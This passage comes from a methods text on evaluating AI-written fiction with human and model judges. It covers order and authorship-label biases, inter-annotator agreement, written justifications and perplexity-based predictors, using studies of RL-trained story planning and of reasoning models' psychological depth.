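Different features matter to different readers. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five collections of stories that 101 readers had rated. For each reader, they trained a model to predict from 17 features of the text which of two stories that person had rated higher. Sentence length, readability and lexical diversity mattered more for lay readers, while sentence rhythm, range of topics, rhetorical variety and changes in sentiment mattered more for critics and professional writers. The two groups mostly read different collections, however,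 so some of the contrast may come from the stories rather than the readers.

An evaluator can add any of these features to the pair-level regression, but should choose a few before looking at the votes, because testing 17 unrelated features at the 5% level gives a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. As with length, a feature that explains the preference isn't necessarily a bias, since a reader who likes well-paced sentences is arguably responding to good writing.

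### Flaws in the procedure

The order of two texts can influence which one human annotators choose, but the effect seems to be small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favoured the second of two chatbot answers by 5.1 percentage points. This may overstate the effect of order, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers. If order caused the whole difference, always coming second would raise a system's win rate by about 2.5 points, far too little to explain RL-Trained's 72.5% win rate over Base (counting ties as half).

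Still, showing each system first in exactly half the pairs takes no extra effort. Random order gives the same balance on average, but with 20 pairs it produces a split of 14 to 6 or more uneven about 12% of the time. An evaluator can measure the effect of order directly by repeating some pairs with the positions swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024) did this with 10% of its comparisons of chatbot answers and found that people's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. A verdict may change only because the annotator was unsure, so the evaluator should check whether the changes favour one position.

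Labeling a text as human-written or AI-generated can have a larger effect. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, report a 2025 experiment using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Each of 556 people saw five pairs, in random left-right order, and chose the passage that better matched a named style. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels ("Human-written, by Queneau" or "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and a third saw the labels reversed. Thirteen language models did the same task.

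| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Models choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the models' by 34.3. The passages were identical in all three conditions, so no measure computed from the text could explain the shift. Part of the effect on people may reflect Queneau's fame rather than a preference for human writing. Haverals and Martin found much the same bias with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those labels only on models.

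Two AI systems would both carry the "AI" label, but annotators may still be able to tell them apart from other clues. A file name can reveal the model, or one system may open with a line like "Here is the rewritten version". Haverals and Martin removed such lines from GPT-4's passages. The evaluator should check the screens that annotators will see and remove anything that identifies a system.

The wording of the question can also mislead judges, at least when the judges are models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked small language models whether a story or a scrambled copy of it was more creative. Two models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. After further training, one of them chose the scrambled copy 60% of the time. The researchers think that an intermediate version of this model took "creative" to mean "unusual". People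 are unlikely to make the same mistake, which makes a scrambled story a good attention check for annotators. It has the same words as the original, so anyone who prefers it probably isn't following the story.

### Positive evidence of better storytelling

If the preference remains after these checks, the evaluator can look for signs that readers were responding to the story itself. Gurung and Lapata provide four kinds of evidence: preferences on separate questions, agreement between annotators, written justifications, and a predictor of quality that doesn't depend on the generated text.

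Their annotators answered five questions about each pair besides the overall one. RL-Trained did much better against Base on some than on others:

| Question | Won–lost–tied | Win rate without ties | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9–8–3 | 52.9% | 0.18 |
| Characters | 7–8–5 | 46.7% | 0.10 |
| Development | 9–8–3 | 52.9% | 0.19 |
| Creativity | 13–3–4 | 81.2% | 0.22 |
| Language | 12–3–5 | 80.0% | 0.06 |
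| Overall | 13–4–3 | 76.5% | 0.21 |

The 80% on language is notable because the two systems' vocabularies were almost equally varied. Annotators may have noticed something that word counts don't measure, such as a striking image. Their answers also varied between questions, which suggests that they weren't just repeating their overall verdict.

Training changed only the plan, so I would expect better plans to improve plot, characters and development, but the systems were roughly level on those three questions. RL-Trained led on creativity (p = 0.02) and language (p = 0.04), though neither lead is significant after correction for five questions. Against Base-Reasoning the pattern is more even, with RL-Trained ahead on all five questions by between 58.8% and 70.6%.

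A clear preference is compatible with low agreement between annotators, such as the kappa of 0.06 on language. Suppose every annotator independently chose RL-Trained 80% of the time, whatever the pair. Two annotators would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. That is exactly the agreement expected by chance when 80% of votes go one way, so kappa would be 0 even though the preference was real. A low kappa means that one vote is weak evidence of which chapter in a particular pair is better. The kappas also come from a different comparison, in which three annotators judged 20 pairs of Base and Base-Reasoning chapters. Gurung and Lapata expected these chapters to be the hardest to tell apart, so agreement on RL-Trained and Base may have been higher.

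Written justifications are more convincing when they cite specific events or phrases. One annotator preferred RL-Trained's chapter to Base-Reasoning's for details such as a secret meeting to find a spell. An annotator commenting on language singled out the phrase "turned into a knife". Gurung and Lapata use such comments only as a sign that annotators engaged with the task.

That restraint is sensible, because people can justify choices they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 online participants to choose between AI responses, then secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one in 200 trials. Some participants didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the response they had turned down. Others also missed the swap, but their reasons still fitted their original choice. A justification can therefore show what a reader noticed in a story without showing why they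 chose it. Someone who doesn't know which system won could count how many justifications mention length, wording, plot or characters.

The separate predictor is how much a plan lowers the perplexity of the real next chapter. It doesn't use the generated chapter, so a longer or wordier chapter can't raise it. Across 60 judgments involving the three similar systems, Gurung and Lapata found a rank correlation of 0.33 (p = 0.01) between this reduction and annotators' preferences.

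That is modest but useful evidence, but it has a serious weakness. Training was designed to raise this number for RL-Trained, and RL-Trained also won more votes, so anything else that made its chapters more appealing could have produced the correlation. The evidence would be more convincing if, among the 20 pairs of RL-Trained and Base chapters, the chapters with the most helpful plans won most often. The results by genre fit only partly. The average improvement was largest for science fiction (1.68%), where RL-Trained won all five votes against Base. But it was smallest for historical fiction (0.60%), where RL-Trained still won 6 to 2, while fantasy had a larger improvement (1.11%) and split 4 to 4.

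Gurung and Lapata also repeated the study with a smaller model of 3 billion parameters:

| RL-Trained compared with Base | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average words | 1,480 and 1,487 | 1,353 and 1,383 |
| Unique words | 33.2% and 32.7% | 34.9% and 35.6% |
| Unseen trigrams | 77.2% and 77.8% | 82.5% and 83.3% |
| RL-Trained's perplexity improvement, by genre | 0.60% to 1.68% | −0.18% to 0.09% |
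| Votes won and lost by RL-Trained | 13–4 (76.5%) | 9–8 (52.9%) |

The surface measures match about equally well at both sizes, but only the larger model's training produced a clear preference. The smaller model also showed almost no perplexity improvement, as we would expect if better plans lead to better chapters. But the difference between the larger model's 13–4 result and the smaller model's 9–8 could easily be chance (p = 0.28 by Fisher's exact test). The 3-billion-parameter Base-Reasoning also beat Base 12 to 8, even though its plans on average made the real chapters harder to predict in every genre.

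Gurung and Lapata's initial experiments provide some of the best evidence that annotators cared about more than length and vocabulary. Annotators almost always preferred the larger model's chapters to the smaller model's, although the larger Base model's chapters were only about 7% longer and their vocabulary was slightly less varied. Even if the longer chapter always had a 15-point advantage, it would win only 65% of the time. Annotators also always preferred the real chapter to a generated one. These experiments show that annotators could recognise large differences in quality, but they do not show that the smaller difference between RL-Trained and Base was one of quality.

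### A second case, with readers and a model judge

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* tests whether models that reason before writing produce stories with more emotional and psychological depth. The researchers used 20 prompts to compare GPT-5, at two reasoning settings, with the older GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They asked for 500-word stories, generated each one up to ten times and kept the version closest to that length. The reasoning models' stories had slightly less varied wording, with an average MATTR of 0.896, compared with 0.907 for the other models' stories.

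Seven undergraduates studying English or psychology judged every pair. They saw the stories side by side in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They gave an overall preference and answered five questions about depth, with no ties allowed. The researchers also used a judge made up of several language model configurations, which scored each story separately on the same five qualities.

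| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model (95% interval) | Pairs in which the judge favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) against GPT-4o | 60.0% (52.6–69.5%) | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) against GPT-4o | 62.9% (55.9–72.7%) | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% (33.7–50.9%) | 19 of 20 |

The 420 overall votes come from only seven people, so chance is still a concern. One reader chose the reasoning model's story 36.7% of the time and another 80.0%. Across six questions and three comparisons, 11 of the 18 results were significant in a model that allowed for differences between readers and between pairs. When the researchers instead resampled the readers, only five were significant. The preference for GPT-5 may therefore not hold for a new group of readers.

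The separate questions help explain the overall votes. Readers chose GPT-5's stories about 69% of the time for empathy, but only 52% to 56% of the time for authenticity. They chose R1's stories 61.4% of the time for provoking emotion and 58.6% for narrative complexity, but 39.3% for engagement. R1 may have written the more complex stories and still lost overall because readers found them less engaging.

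Two readers gave the same overall preference only 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Their comments suggest that they valued different things. On one pair that split 4 to 3, one reader liked a story for being straightforward, while another preferred the other story for its deeper characterisation. Readers did agree when the difference was clear enough. All seven chose the same story about a robot that kills a human, and one quoted a line from it that they found philosophical. Forcing a choice may have lowered agreement by making readers guess when they had no preference.

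On the five questions about depth, the model judge favoured the reasoning model 89.0% of the time, compared with 58.0% for readers. Part of the gap comes from converting the judge's scores into wins. R1's average lead over V3 was only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but the lead was consistent, so R1 won 19 of 20 pairs. The judge also tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (r = −0.70), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences.

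The researchers had chosen this judge because its scores correlated fairly well (0.646) with human ratings of an older set of stories, which varied much more in quality. They also tried five configurations of the judge, and all five favoured the reasoning models, at rates from 77.5% to 96.3%. Readers disagreed with the model judges even though the judges agreed with one another. The researchers recommend comparing a judge with human readers on the same kind of stories it will evaluate.
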